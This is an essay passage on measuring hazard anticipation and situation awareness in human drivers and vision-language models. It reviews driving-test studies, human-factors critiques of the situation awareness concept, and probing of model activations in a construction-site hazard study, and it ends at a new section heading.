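Crundall ran three experiments with this method in 2016. Viewers named the source of the hazard, said where it was and predicted what would happen next. Each answer was worth two points. In one experiment, 42 drivers saw clips that ended at one of three moments. The earliest was when the precursor first became visible, for example when a pedestrian's head appeared.

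| Where the clip ended | Score for accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately before the hazard | 88.1% | 4.3 |
| About 0.8 seconds earlier | 79.1% | 4.0 |
| About 1.25 seconds earlier | 56.9% | 3.7 |

Accuracy fell by nine percentage points when the clips ended 0.8 seconds earlier, and by another 22 when they ended less than half a second before that. A score on this kind of test therefore means little unless the tester reports where the clips ended. Experienced drivers did better overall (79.9% against 69.5%), and the gap did not change significantly with the cut. At the earliest cut, viewers had picked up useful information that they did not trust, since they were right more than half the time but no more confident than they were about clips with no hazard.

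Another of Crundall's experiments compared ten clips of hidden hazards with ten of visible ones. Experienced drivers did about equally well on both. Novices did much worse when the hazard was hidden but nearly matched the experienced drivers when it was visible. A test made up of visible hazards, such as pedestrians drifting towards the kerb, might therefore show little difference between novices and experienced drivers.

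Precursors can be subtler than a parked van. In one clip that Ventsislavova and Crundall used, the car in front pulls over, so the driver has to go round it. Another car is visible in the right-hand mirror, then disappears because it has moved into the blind spot and is about to overtake. The clue is the car's disappearance, which a viewer could not detect from the last frame alone.

The third experiment varied the length of the clips. Novices did worse on clips of about 44 seconds than on clips of about 24 seconds, while experienced drivers did about equally well on both, though the evidence for a difference between the groups was marginal. Crundall interprets this as a sign that prediction requires less effort from experienced drivers.

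The prediction test separated the groups far better than the computer-generated clips did. On the same measure, an experienced driver would outscore a novice roughly 75% of the time in the weakest of the three experiments and 96% of the time in the strongest. These figures probably overstate how well the test works. The samples were small, with 30 to 42 university students in each. In the experiment with the largest difference, the "experienced" drivers had been driving for an average of 3.7 years and the novices for 2.1, and it's hard to believe that 19 more months of driving could raise scores from 54% to 78%. Crundall himself wanted other researchers to repeat the experiments before anyone replaced the click test.

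He also noted that nobody could mark spoken answers from every learner driver in the country. Ventsislavova and Crundall therefore tried a multiple-choice version, with four options based on earlier viewers' answers. It separated novices from experienced drivers about as well as free answers did. Free answers are still safer for testing a language model, because the options can reveal the hazard.

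### Three questions from Spain

Castro, Padilla and colleagues (2014) adapted the prediction method for Spanish drivers in *Development and validation of the Spanish hazard perception test*. Gugliotta, Ventsislavova and colleagues (2017) developed it further in *Are Situation Awareness and Decision-Making in driving totally conscious processes?*, using 16 clips filmed in Granada, which they showed to 121 drivers. After each clip cut to black, the drivers answered three questions worth up to two points each.

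For "What is the hazard?", drivers scored two points for a specific answer like "the green car" and one point for a vaguer answer like "a car". For "Where is it located?", they marked a cross on a line drawing of the last frame, from which the researchers had removed every possible hazard. They scored two points for marking the right spot and one point for marking within a centimetre of it. For "What happens next?", they scored two points for an exact description and one point for an incomplete but broadly correct answer. Learners did worse than experienced drivers at saying what the hazard was and where it was.

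Gugliotta and colleagues use the three questions to examine perception, comprehension and projection. This is the closest that driving researchers have come to Endsley's approach, but the questions match those three processes only loosely. A driver must understand something about the green car to pick it out as the hazard, so the first question tests comprehension as well as perception. The second mostly tests perception. A driver who picks the wrong car will usually get all three questions wrong, whether her mistake began in perception, comprehension or projection.

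Drivers answered an added fourth question, "What would you do in this situation?", more accurately than the other three. So people, too, can choose a suitable response without being able to say what they are responding to.

### Click or predict?

In *A novel driving assessment combining hazard perception, hazard prediction and theory questions*, Crundall, Van Loon and colleagues (2021) compared the click and prediction formats using the same animated material, similar in quality to the official test. They tested 60 learners and 60 experienced drivers on ten hazards, giving each driver only one format. Earlier studies with filmed clips had found the prediction format superior, but in this study both formats distinguished learners from experienced drivers well. Some hazards suited one format better than the other, and Crundall and colleagues suggest that a future test could combine the two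 formats.

In this study, people who played more driving video games did worse on the click version, but their gaming had no such relationship with their prediction scores. This fits the complaint that a click reflects more than anticipation. Learners also did about as well as experienced drivers on eleven questions about the rules of the road. Knowing the rules therefore seems not to be enough to anticipate hazards, so a language model's ability to recite the Highway Code does not show that it would expect the child.

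### What a machine test would need

Horswill and his colleague Mark Wetton had already worked out how to design a good test for people. Their earlier paper, Wetton, Horswill and colleagues (2010), in *The development and validation of two complementary measures of drivers' hazard perception*, tried to separate the different processes involved in responding to a hazard. In 2011 they and their co-workers set out five principles, which Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, summarise for the road agencies of Australia and New Zealand:

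1. The test should measure hazard perception and nothing else.
2. It should separate people by that skill and not by their reaction speed, so each scene needs enough early clues for a skilled viewer to see the hazard coming.
3. The scenes should be genuine, because staged ones may lack the clues that precede real hazards.
4. The instructions should say clearly what counts as a hazard and when to respond.
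5. The test should be able to identify inappropriate responses and catch cheats.

The third principle is open to dispute, since the computer-generated clips work even though they are artificial. Artificial scenes are also the easiest way to make a safe copy of a dangerous scene. But the designer has to put the clues in, and if a clue such as the ball is left out, the danger can be anticipated only by luck.

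These principles lead to three main requirements for testing machines. The scenes have to move, because many precursors are changes, like the car that vanishes from the mirror. They have to contain real precursors, which are cues that would lead a skilled driver to expect this particular hazard. And they have to stop before the hazard is obvious, because otherwise the model only has to describe what it sees. The fifth principle adds the familiar need for safe scenes.

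Three recent sets of tests for vision-language models meet these requirements to very different degrees: *INSIGHT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026).

| | Scenes | Where they stop | Safe scenes | What the model must give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 still images from driving videos | No cut | None | The area that needs attention |
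| Liu and colleagues | 523 driving scenes, five frames from each | Before the hazard is visible | None | The precursor, the risk and an action |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,648 videos of roads, protests, arson and ships | Before the incident | About half | Risk or no risk, with reasons |

Chen and colleagues' study meets none of the three main requirements. One person looked at each image for up to five seconds and drew a box around the area most likely to become hazardous, and two others checked 100 of the 1,000 images. Nobody recorded what happened next. A high score therefore means that the model tends to pick the same areas as this person. That may be useful for directing a car's attention, but it isn't evidence that the model anticipated anything.

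The test by Liu and colleagues is the closest to the hazard prediction test. For each scene, experts marked when a precursor appeared, when the hazard itself became visible, and when the collision or near miss happened. The typical gap between precursor and hazard was 1.63 seconds. The model receives five frames from the two seconds before the cut. These might show a car ahead braking for no visible reason, and the model has to infer what might be there.

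They tested seven small models (up to 8 billion parameters) before and after training them for the task. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 1. Scores for identifying the hazard rose from 0.22–0.36 before training to 0.27–0.45 afterwards, and scores for recommending a suitable action rose from 0.27–0.60 to 0.77–0.83. Training therefore improved the models' recommendations much more than their ability to identify the hazard.

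These scores are hard to interpret because the study has no human comparison. A score of 0.45 might be poor, or it might be close to what a good driver could manage from five frames. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones, so the results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. And because every scene leads to a hazard, the test can't show whether a model would expect one behind every braking car. Liu and colleagues did mark the models down for inventing hazards, and even the best trained model scored only 0.26 on this measure, where 1 would mean no unsupported claims.

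Luo and colleagues include safe scenes, and they tested people too. On the car-crash clips, the best of their 16 models scored 0.69 and people scored 0.98. The measure is F1, which combines the share of risky clips that the model caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. About half of the car clips are risky, so a program that answered "risk" every time would score 0.67. On the arson clips it would score 0.72, which is higher than any of the models scored. The best model is therefore much further behind people than it appears from these scores. But the researchers deliberately picked videos on which five models had disagreed, so the gap is probably narrower on ordinary footage, and newer models have since appeared.

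In their most interesting experiment, they scrambled the clips. On car crashes, the average score was 0.67 with the frames in order, 0.68 with the frames shuffled and 0.68 with the clip running backwards. In most of these runs the models received only one frame per second, and a risky car clip lasts 1.4 seconds on average, so there were often too few frames to shuffle. But Luo and colleagues repeated the car-crash test at ten frames per second and got almost the same result.

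They conclude that the models rely on what is in the frames and make little use of their order. This may be partly because of the clips. Models did about as well with only the last frame as with the whole clip, and the last frame comes immediately before the incident, when the evidence is strongest. Crundall found that people also did best when the clip ran right up to the hazard. If one late frame is enough to answer the question, a model can answer without following the movement, so the test can't show whether it is able to follow it.

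Many of the videos in both benchmarks also come from YouTube, so a model may have been trained on them, including the crash. This would be a more serious version of the learners' advantage on the unusual clip, and the simplest way to prevent it is to use new footage.

A better test could measure how early the model anticipates the danger, as the click does, and also show what it expects, as the prediction does. Suppose a tester takes new footage of the ball and the van and makes a set of clips from it, one stopping at each tenth of a second between the ball's first appearance and the child's. The tester shows each clip to a hundred fresh copies of the model and asks what happens next. If 10 copies mention a child when the clip stops 1.5 seconds before the child appears, 50 when it stops a second before and 90 when it stops half a second before, then the model typically anticipates the child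 by about a second. The test needs no scoring window, so a model that is quicker than people gets credit for it.

The tester would then repeat the exercise with only the last frame of each version, and with a second film in which the ball lies still in the road throughout. The two balls look the same in a single frame, but only the rolling one suggests that a child is about to follow.

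## The case for judging performance instead of levels

If a car slows before it reaches the van, the child is safer, whatever the driver or the software was aware of. Several researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, doubt that testers gain much by also asking about awareness. John Flach objects to using awareness as an explanation. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel think awareness is a bad scientific concept. Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon keep the concept but say awareness belongs to whole systems, not to individuals.

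### Awareness as its own cause

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, accepted that "situation awareness" is a useful description. Saying that pilots keep track of events better with one display than with another invites research into why. He objected to treating awareness as an object inside the pilot that causes good flying. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To explain an accident by a cause, an investigator needs some evidence of the cause besides the accident.
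2. When investigators say that a driver hit a child because she had lost awareness, their evidence for the loss is often just that she hit the child.
3. In those cases, the loss of awareness doesn't explain the accident. It only describes it again.

The argument is valid, but its second premise isn't true of every method. If a tester stops the drive before the child appears, and the driver can't say that there is a ball in the road, the tester has evidence of poor awareness before anything has gone wrong. Freeze probes therefore avoid the circularity, unless researchers reintroduce it when they analyse the results. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, accuse Endsley of reintroducing it by averaging only the statistically significant links between awareness and performance.

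Charles Billings, an aviation researcher, went further than Flach. In his commentary for Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference, he said that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction". But soon afterwards he listed an operator's state of awareness among the things that investigators can evaluate. Perhaps he meant that researchers can measure whether a pilot knows her altitude and where the other aircraft are, and that "awareness" is only a name for all such knowledge together. That view is compatible with SAGAT, which counts correct answers about particular things.

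### Folk models

Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint is about the concept itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, take as their main example "complacency", the idea that people stop checking an automated system because they trust it too much. They call it a folk model, meaning roughly a piece of everyday psychology that researchers have adopted as a theory. Their argument is:

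1. A scientific concept should break a large idea into specific things that researchers can measure, and evidence should be able to prove it wrong.
2. Folk models put one label in place of another ("he didn't check" becomes "he was complacent"), and no evidence can refute them.
3. People also stretch them to cover situations that they were never meant for.
4. Researchers should therefore pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to the characteristics of people's performance.

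The same criticism applies less clearly to situation awareness. Endsley divided it into three levels, and testers divide those levels into queries with right and wrong answers, so she has done more than replace one label with another.

The charge about evidence is harder to answer, because no single drive can refute the theory. If a driver answers every query correctly and still hits the child, a defender can say that her awareness was good but her braking was bad, and if she answers every query wrong and avoids the child, that she was lucky. A large number of drives could refute it. If drivers who answered more queries correctly were no better at avoiding children over several hundred drives, it would be hard to argue that awareness matters much to driving. Researchers would have to say beforehand how big a difference they expected, and then report all the results.

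The warning about stretching a concept is fair, especially for anyone who takes a model that began with military pilots and applies it to software.

### Judging people by what we know now

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, worries about how people use the phrase outside the laboratory. He reports that 85% of Australian transport investigators' accident reports from 1996 referred to a loss of situation awareness. American investigators cited loss of situation awareness, together with complacency, to explain why a crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in a crash that killed 49 people. In another case, prosecutors argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people.

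He thinks such verdicts are almost empty:

1. There are always more facts in a situation than anyone can have in mind.
2. After an accident, investigators know which of those facts mattered.
3. They can therefore always find an important fact that the person didn't have in mind.
4. "Loss of situation awareness" is a name for this gap, so it shows only that investigators know more now than the person knew then.

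Dekker imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The doctor agrees that good care requires accurate situation awareness. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that a combination of drugs had caused this patient problems 18 years earlier, in another state. The doctor didn't know, and the lawyer ends the questioning there.

This objection is powerful against judging the doctor by everything that was true, but weaker against a standard that Billings borrowed from the psychologist Richard Pew, who distinguished ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation perfectly. Attainable awareness is what a perfect observer could get from the information available at the time, and actual awareness is what the person had. In the street with the van, ideal awareness includes the child, but attainable awareness includes only the ball and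 a good reason to expect a child. It's fair to criticise a driver for falling short of attainable awareness. If attainable awareness is too low, that is a problem for the designers of the equipment or the road, and the driver isn't to blame for it.

Engineers can make the same mistake with a machine. After a crash, they might pause the video at the frame in which a child's shoe is visible under the van and conclude that the software missed it. But the software may have processed thousands of similar dark patches under other vans, nearly all of them shadows. The engineers should run it on those scenes too, and decide what counts as enough evidence before they look at the results. Unlike people who investigate human error, they can read the software's record of what it detected, as they could after the fatal crash involving an Uber test car in 2018.

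### When the whole system loses awareness

Salmon, Walker and Stanton, in *Broken components versus broken systems*, agree with nearly all of Dekker's criticism but want to keep the concept of situation awareness. They argue that awareness belongs to the whole system, because safe work usually depends on information spread across several people and machines, none of which has all of it. Asking whether one part noticed a danger may therefore be the wrong question.

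Stanton, Stewart and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, defined distributed situation awareness as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which devices as well as people could hold. Stanton, Salmon and Walker, in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models*, apply the idea to Air France flight 447. The aeroplane's systems were not aware of its airspeed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the crew didn't know why. Researchers can study a case like this without interrupting anyone's work, by mapping who or what had access to each piece of information, when they had it, and how it passed between them.

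Salmon, Walker and Stanton's main example is a 2007 collision near Kerang, Australia. A lorry driver continued towards a level crossing as a passenger train approached, and eleven train passengers died. The official investigators found no fault with the train, the lorry, the road or the warning devices. They said the driver had not responded adequately, for reasons they could not determine. Prosecutors charged him, but a jury acquitted him.

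The driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train. He checked the warning lights but did not register that they were flashing. Reports of earlier near misses at the crossing had not reached the people who needed them, a risk assessment had rated the crossing as less urgent than it was, money for upgrades was short, and physical features hid the train from view. Salmon, Walker and Stanton attribute the loss of awareness to the system rather than the driver.

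Their list of causes is much more useful than "the driver lost awareness". Their conclusion is less convincing, because both can be true: the driver did not know that a train was coming, and the system had made that likely. They also criticise the barriers and extra warnings that the authorities later installed, saying these treat the driver as a broken part. Yet they count the delay in fitting barriers among the system's failures. A barrier seems a good way to fix the system, since it works even when a driver expects no train.

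Attributing awareness to the whole system doesn't remove Flach's circle either. Salmon, Walker and Stanton answer the question of why the system lost awareness by saying that awareness emerges from the system as a whole. Their answer explains where they think awareness is, but not how to establish that the system had lost it without using the crash as evidence. Researchers could establish this with maps of who knew what, like the ones Salmon, Walker and Stanton draw, if they based the maps on records made before the accident.

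Endsley rejects the idea that a display can be aware of anything. She also objects that, on this view, it would be enough for the information to be somewhere in the system. This second objection isn't quite fair. In their version of Dekker's courtroom scene, Salmon, Walker and Stanton have the doctor say that the system may have held the drug history but never passed it on, and they count this as a failure. But to find such a failure, someone must ask whether a particular part had the information when it needed it, which brings back the question about individual parts.

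The distinction matters for automated vehicles, to which Salmon and Plant (2022) extend distributed awareness. Suppose a car's camera records the ball, but the tracking software discards it as litter, so the planning software, which sets the speed, never receives it. The car as a whole has failed to notice the danger, but an engineer still has to find where the information about the ball was lost. *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces many of the field's troubles to its habit of treating people as components of a system. Whether or not that criticism is right, it doesn't apply to tracking software, which is a component that an engineer can replace.

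### Endsley's replies

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviewed the criticisms of her model and concluded that they rest on misreadings of it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, in *Situation Awareness* (2015), strongly endorsed the concept of situation awareness and agreed with her about the fallacies she identified.

Many critics describe the model as a fixed sequence in which people collect facts, interpret them and then predict. Endsley answers that the levels don't have to occur in that order, and that expectations guide perception, as they do for the driver passing a school. This is a good answer, and her original diagram supports it by including a feedback loop. But if people can predict correctly without first registering every relevant fact, testers can't take a wrong answer about perception as proof that the problem started there.

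Flach was not satisfied either, and argued in *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!* (2015) that Endsley's approach treats the mind and the situation as two separate things, when they work as one. This matters in practice because people change the situations they are in, as the psychologists Kip Smith and Peter Hancock pointed out in 1995. A driver can move out towards the middle of the road to see past the van, and then there is more for her to know. Performance tests in a simulator or on a track allow this, but video tests and still images sent to a vision-language model do not.

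Stanton and colleagues point out that experts tend to have less detailed mental pictures than novices because they have compressed the details into patterns, so an expert might do worse on a long list of factual questions. Endsley's procedure reduces this problem by asking only about what people need to know for their goals. It doesn't remove the problem, because an expert may no longer need some of the facts that a novice does.

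Endsley's most important reply, and the one her method depends on, is that awareness can be good while performance is bad. Stanton and colleagues cite earlier work by Adams, Tenney and Pew, who noted that the reverse is also possible, since a pilot can perform well with very little awareness when the autopilot is on. If each can be good without the other, awareness can't simply be another name for performance. This reply defeats Flach's charge of circularity wherever testers measure awareness separately, but it also lets defenders of the theory explain away any single result that goes against it. None of these replies answers Dekker's hindsight argument, because it concerns what investigators and courts do with the concept.

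### What the critics would measure

Testers who follow Dekker and Hollnagel's advice to concentrate on performance have to create dangers that call for a visible response. At the 1995 conference, Pritchett, Hansman and Johnson presented a paper on this method, already known as "testable responses". In a simulation, the tester stages an event that anyone aware of it should respond to in a particular way, then watches for that response.

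For an automated car, the tester could set up the street on a closed track, with a ball on a string and a foam dummy in place of the child. The car makes fifty runs in which the ball rolls out and fifty in which it doesn't. The tester measures how far from the van the car begins to slow and how fast it is going when it passes. Both measures reflect anticipation, because the car can slow before the dummy moves. Speed matters because, at a firm braking rate of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 miles an hour but only about 6 from 20. The runs without a ball would show whether the car simply drives slowly past every van.

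The systems view suggests testing recovery as well. The tester could cover a camera or delay the planning software, then see whether the radar, the emergency brake or a human safety driver prevents the collision. The equivalent test for an AI agent about to delete somebody's records is whether the records survive, because the agent stops, the computer requires confirmation, or somebody has kept a backup.

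In these tests, the wording of a question can't give away the danger, and nobody has to remember anything. They also work on driving software that can't answer questions. However, a good result for the whole system may be weak evidence about any one of its parts. An agent that deletes files carelessly will pass if there is always a backup during testing, but it will do serious damage on a computer without one.

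### Two cars that brake alike

Imagine two cars that slow by the same amount, at the same moment, in every scene on the track. Car A's software registers the ball and predicts that a child may follow. Car B's software makes no such prediction and slows whenever something small and round crosses the lane. What do we add by saying that Car A noticed the hazard and Car B noticed only the ball?

The critics can fairly answer that we add nothing about the scenes on the track, where a child is equally safe with either car. The cars behave differently when the scenes change. If an empty scooter rolls out from behind the van, Car A may still slow down, while Car B drives on because a scooter isn't round. If the wind blows an orange across an empty motorway, Car B brakes for it, though Car A has no reason to.

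The tester could add scooters and oranges to the track, as a critic will suggest. That would work, and it means that "noticing" can be defined as behaviour over a wider range of scenes. But there are too many possible scenes to try them all, and nothing in the original results would lead her to try scooters. She thinks of them because she suspects that Car B is responding to roundness. She needs a guess about the cause to know which behaviour to test.

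The cause of a failure also matters for fixing it. Suppose both cars hit the dummy behind a grey scooter at dusk. Car A failed because its camera could not pick out the scooter, so it may need only a better camera. Car B would have ignored the scooter even in full daylight, so a better camera would not help. The tester could tell these causes apart from behaviour alone by repeating the run with a bright yellow scooter, since only Car A would slow down.

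If the cars still behaved alike after every such change to the scene and to their own parts, the critics would be right that calling one of them aware made no difference to anyone's safety. But no tester can check every change. She has to decide from a few hundred runs whether to let the car onto streets she hasn't tested.

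## The case for looking past answers to gaze, bodily signals and model internals

A tester who has to judge a car from a few hundred runs might learn more by examining its software. Car A's software predicts that a child may follow the ball and Car B's doesn't, even if nothing on the track reveals the difference. People who hold the fourth view of measurement look for evidence of noticing inside the observer, because an observer can register a danger without reporting it or acting on it. A driver might tense up as she passes the van but be unable to say why a minute later. A vision-language model might process the ball but leave it out of its answer and write about the weather.

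Researchers studying people mostly have to rely on outward signs such as eye movements and sweat. With a model, they can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, and change those numbers to see what happens.

### Where drivers look

Hazard tests that use eye tracking usually measure the time to first fixation, which is how long a viewer takes to look directly at the hazard. This shows how much of a slow response was spent finding the hazard and how much was spent deciding what to do about it.

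Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues (2010), in *The development of hazard perception*, showed 90 traffic photographs for two seconds each to 20 inexperienced and 20 experienced drivers. The drivers pressed a key if they would have braked or slowed down. They all started their search from the top left corner. Experienced drivers pressed the key sooner, but they didn't find the hazard significantly faster. They gained nearly all their advantage between first looking at the hazard and pressing the key. The two groups pressed for about the same share of the photographs, so the experienced drivers were not simply readier to brake.

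Huestegge and colleagues' result suggests that novices need more practice at judging what they see. If the researchers had recorded only the key presses, they might have concluded that novices need to learn where to look. But a photograph shows the hazard from the start, so the timings can't show whether an experienced driver watches the pavement behind a van before anyone appears there. The timings also cover only photographs for which the driver pressed the key, so they leave out hazards that a novice never responds to. The evidence from video is mixed. *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response* cites video experiments in which novices looked at hazards as early as experienced drivers did, while Raftery and Wundersitz cite others in which the time to first fixation differed between groups of drivers.

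Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Did you look at the moose?*, call fixation, or looking directly at something, a poor indicator of awareness. Drivers pick up a good deal from the edge of their vision without looking at it directly. They can also look straight at something and miss it, as the lorry driver at Kerang did with the flashing lights, and as radiologists have done with an anomaly on a scan. Even when a driver looks at the van, her gaze doesn't show whether she is wondering who is behind it or reading the plumber's phone number on its side.

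Vision-language models have something similar to gaze, called attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes to each step of the computation. As with gaze, attention to an object doesn't guarantee that the model has recognized it. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) cites research in which a model's attention fell on the right part of a picture, but the model misidentified the object there.

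### Sweating before the hazard

Sweat makes skin conduct electricity better, and the nerves that prepare the body for action control the sweat glands. A brief rise in skin conductance therefore suggests that something has aroused a person, even if they say nothing. The doctoral thesis *Driving as You Feel* (Kinnear, 2009) tested whether experienced drivers show this rise before a hazard has fully developed. The idea came from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who proposed that people learn to associate situations with bodily feelings, which then guide their later decisions.

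Kinnear showed 12 hazard perception clips to 11 learners, 21 inexperienced drivers and 18 experienced ones. They wore electrodes on two fingers of one hand and used a slider to rate the danger from moment to moment. Kinnear counted a skin response as anticipatory if it came in roughly the first three-quarters of the time between the hazard's source appearing and the filmed car braking or swerving.

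On average, experienced drivers had an anticipatory response in 65% of the clips, inexperienced drivers in 32% and learners in 24%. The three groups' slider ratings over the same periods did not differ significantly. Among the inexperienced drivers, the 12 who had driven less than 1,000 miles in the past year averaged 22%, and the six who had driven more averaged 52%. Six people are too few to establish a learning curve, but Kinnear points out that new drivers' crash risk also falls sharply over about their first 1,000 miles.

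The experienced drivers' bodies may have registered something that their ratings left out, but Kinnear admits that the experiment can't determine what caused the responses, which might reflect mental effort instead of unease. Every clip also contained a hazard, so experienced drivers may respond more to traffic of any kind. In an earlier experiment in the thesis, which used still pictures and included safe scenes, experienced drivers' skin responded to 34% of the pictures of developing hazards and 28% of the safe ones.

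Chirles, Ehsani and colleagues (2021), including Kinnear, ran a better check in the United States, reported in *Skin Conductance Responses of Learner and Licensed Drivers*. They showed 38 young drivers 30 clips in which a hazard developed and 30 of routine driving. Licensed drivers had a skin conductance response to 35% of the hazard clips and learners to 24%, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.069). The drivers as a whole responded to 29% of the hazard clips and 24% of the routine ones, which wasn't a significant difference either. Chirles and colleagues suggest that their dashcam clips lacked the long build-up of the British ones. That may be the reason, but a signal that is nearly as common during routine driving as when a hazard develops is poor evidence that a particular driver noticed a particular danger.

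### How a linear probe works

A model doesn't sweat, but researchers can record its activations, the numbers that it computes at each of its layers. There are thousands of them at every layer, and none comes with a label such as "ball". A linear probe tests whether some weighted sum of these numbers tracks a property that interests the researcher. To find out whether a model registers the ball, a tester could build a probe as follows:

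1. She collects several hundred paired scenes of streets with parked vans. In one scene of each pair, a ball rolls into the road.
2. She runs the model on every scene and saves its activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h.
3. She takes most of the pairs and fits one weight to each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high when there is a ball and low when there isn't. The probe's estimate is p = σ(w·h + c). Here w is the list of weights, c is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1.
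4. She tries the probe on the pairs that she left out. She must keep the two scenes of a pair together, because otherwise the probe could benefit from having met the same street during fitting.
5. She repeats this at other layers to find where the ball becomes readable.

None of this changes the model. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scene with the ball than to a randomly chosen scene without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

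Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explain that the classifier used as a probe should be simple because a powerful one could solve the problem by itself, so its success might reveal more about the probe than about the model. They also give a mathematical reason for choosing linear probes. Under standard assumptions, if two models always produce identical output scores, each model's final-layer activations are a stretched, rotated and shifted version of the other's. A fair family of probes should therefore read the same things from both models. Lee and Kondor prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this condition while remaining simple, and linear probes are the simplest useful ones.

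### Readable does not mean used

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. A thermometer can measure a driver's skin temperature, but she doesn't use that temperature to decide how to steer. A model's activations may likewise contain traces of the ball, the time of day and the make of the camera without any of them affecting the speed it recommends.

To find out what the model uses, researchers change some of its activations and watch its output. They can set activations to zero (ablation), copy them from a run on one scene into a run on another (patching), or push them in a chosen direction, such as one found with a probe (steering).

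Suppose the model recommends 15 miles an hour when there is a ball and 25 when there isn't. The tester runs it on the scene without the ball but patches in one layer's activations from the scene with the ball. If the recommendation drops to 15, those activations affect the recommended speed. Since the scenes differ only in the ball, the information that lowers the speed is probably about the ball.

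A test is harder to interpret when the researchers' intervention has no effect. Zhou cites a warning that visual information can reach a model's answer by more than one route, so the model may use another route when researchers block one.

### The worker and the excavator

Zhou used probes and causal tests together to study a practical problem. Construction firms would like vision-language models to warn them when a worker might be hit by an excavator, but the models raise far too many false alarms. When a model gives a warning about a worker who is well clear of the machine, Zhou considers three possible explanations:

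- In a perception failure, the model misses the worker or the excavator. Probes should then have trouble finding one of them. Most mistakes should be missed hazards, because a model that sees no worker has no reason to raise an alarm.
- In a relation failure, the model registers both but not how far apart they are. Probes should find the worker and the excavator but not the distance, and moving the worker should have no consistent effect on the answer.
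- In a decision failure, the model registers all of this, and its danger score rises when the worker is closer. But it has learned to associate workers and excavators with danger so strongly that it raises the alarm wherever the worker stands.

Counting wrong answers can't separate these explanations. Zhou started with photographs of real sites, cut out one worker, removed everyone else, and made two versions of each scene, with the same worker pasted near the excavator in one and far from it in the other, on roughly the same strip of ground. After checking the results by eye, Zhou had 355 paired scenes. Zhou then asked two small, openly available models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, whether the visible worker was in the excavator's operating zone, or close enough to it to be at risk, and allowed only the answers HAZARD and SAFE.

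Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified all of them as hazardous. Distance made little difference to these classifications. Even in the quarter of scenes where the worker was furthest away, Qwen classified 66% as hazardous. The worker's position did affect the danger scores, though. Qwen gave the near scene the higher score in 79% of pairs, and InternVL did so in 73%.

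### Splitting the danger score

Zhou explains this combination by dividing each model's danger score S into parts:

S = b + Δr + ε

S measures how strongly the model favours HAZARD over SAFE, and the model answers HAZARD when S is above zero. The offset b is the average score of a far scene. The variable r is 1 for a near scene and 0 for a far one, and the relational shift Δ is the average rise in the score when the worker moves close. ε is whatever else varies from scene to scene.

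A model that judged distance well would have a negative b and a Δ large enough to lift near scenes above zero. For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. A typical far scene therefore scored 0.68, a 66% probability of HAZARD, and moving the worker close raised the probability only to about 79%. The ratio b/Δ measures the offset relative to the effect of distance.

| | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Near scenes called hazardous | 85% | 100% |
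| Far scenes called hazardous | 74% | 100% |
| Offset b | 0.68 | 8.03 |
| Relational shift Δ | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Ratio b/Δ | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| AUROC of the model's own danger score, near against far | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| AUROC of a linear probe, near against far | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The last two rows of the table are the best evidence for a decision failure. A linear probe on the models' activations separated near scenes from far ones much better than the models' own danger scores did. The probe worked better on InternVL than on the other model, even though InternVL's answers were worse.

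Besides being too high overall, Qwen's danger score also contained less information about distance than its activations did. Requiring a higher score before counting an answer as HAZARD would have corrected the offset, but even with the best possible threshold, Qwen would have judged only about 65% of the scenes correctly, while the probe judged 75% correctly.

### What set off the alarm

A high offset might come from the worker, the excavator or the question. Zhou tested this by showing the models the same scenes without a worker. Qwen wrote HAZARD for 76% of the scenes with a distant worker but only 11% of those with no worker. Adding a worker far from the excavator raised its score by 1.48, and moving that worker close added another 0.62. So the worker's presence affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position did.

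For InternVL the ratio was 3.2, but removing the worker didn't stop any of its alarms, so an excavator and a question about danger were enough to trigger them. Zhou describes both models as reacting to the combination of worker and machine, but this explains only Qwen's false alarms, because InternVL would have raised the alarm without the worker.

Perception failure is harder to rule out than Zhou suggests. Probes identified workers and excavators almost perfectly, but they did so in 194 unedited photographs, where the workers were often easier to see than in the edited scenes. Every edited scene contained a worker, yet when Zhou asked Qwen directly whether one was visible, it answered yes only 62% of the time. Still, Qwen must have registered most of these workers in some form, because removing them stopped most of the alarms. Something can therefore affect a model's decision without appearing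 in its answer to a direct question.

### Trying to remove the false alarms

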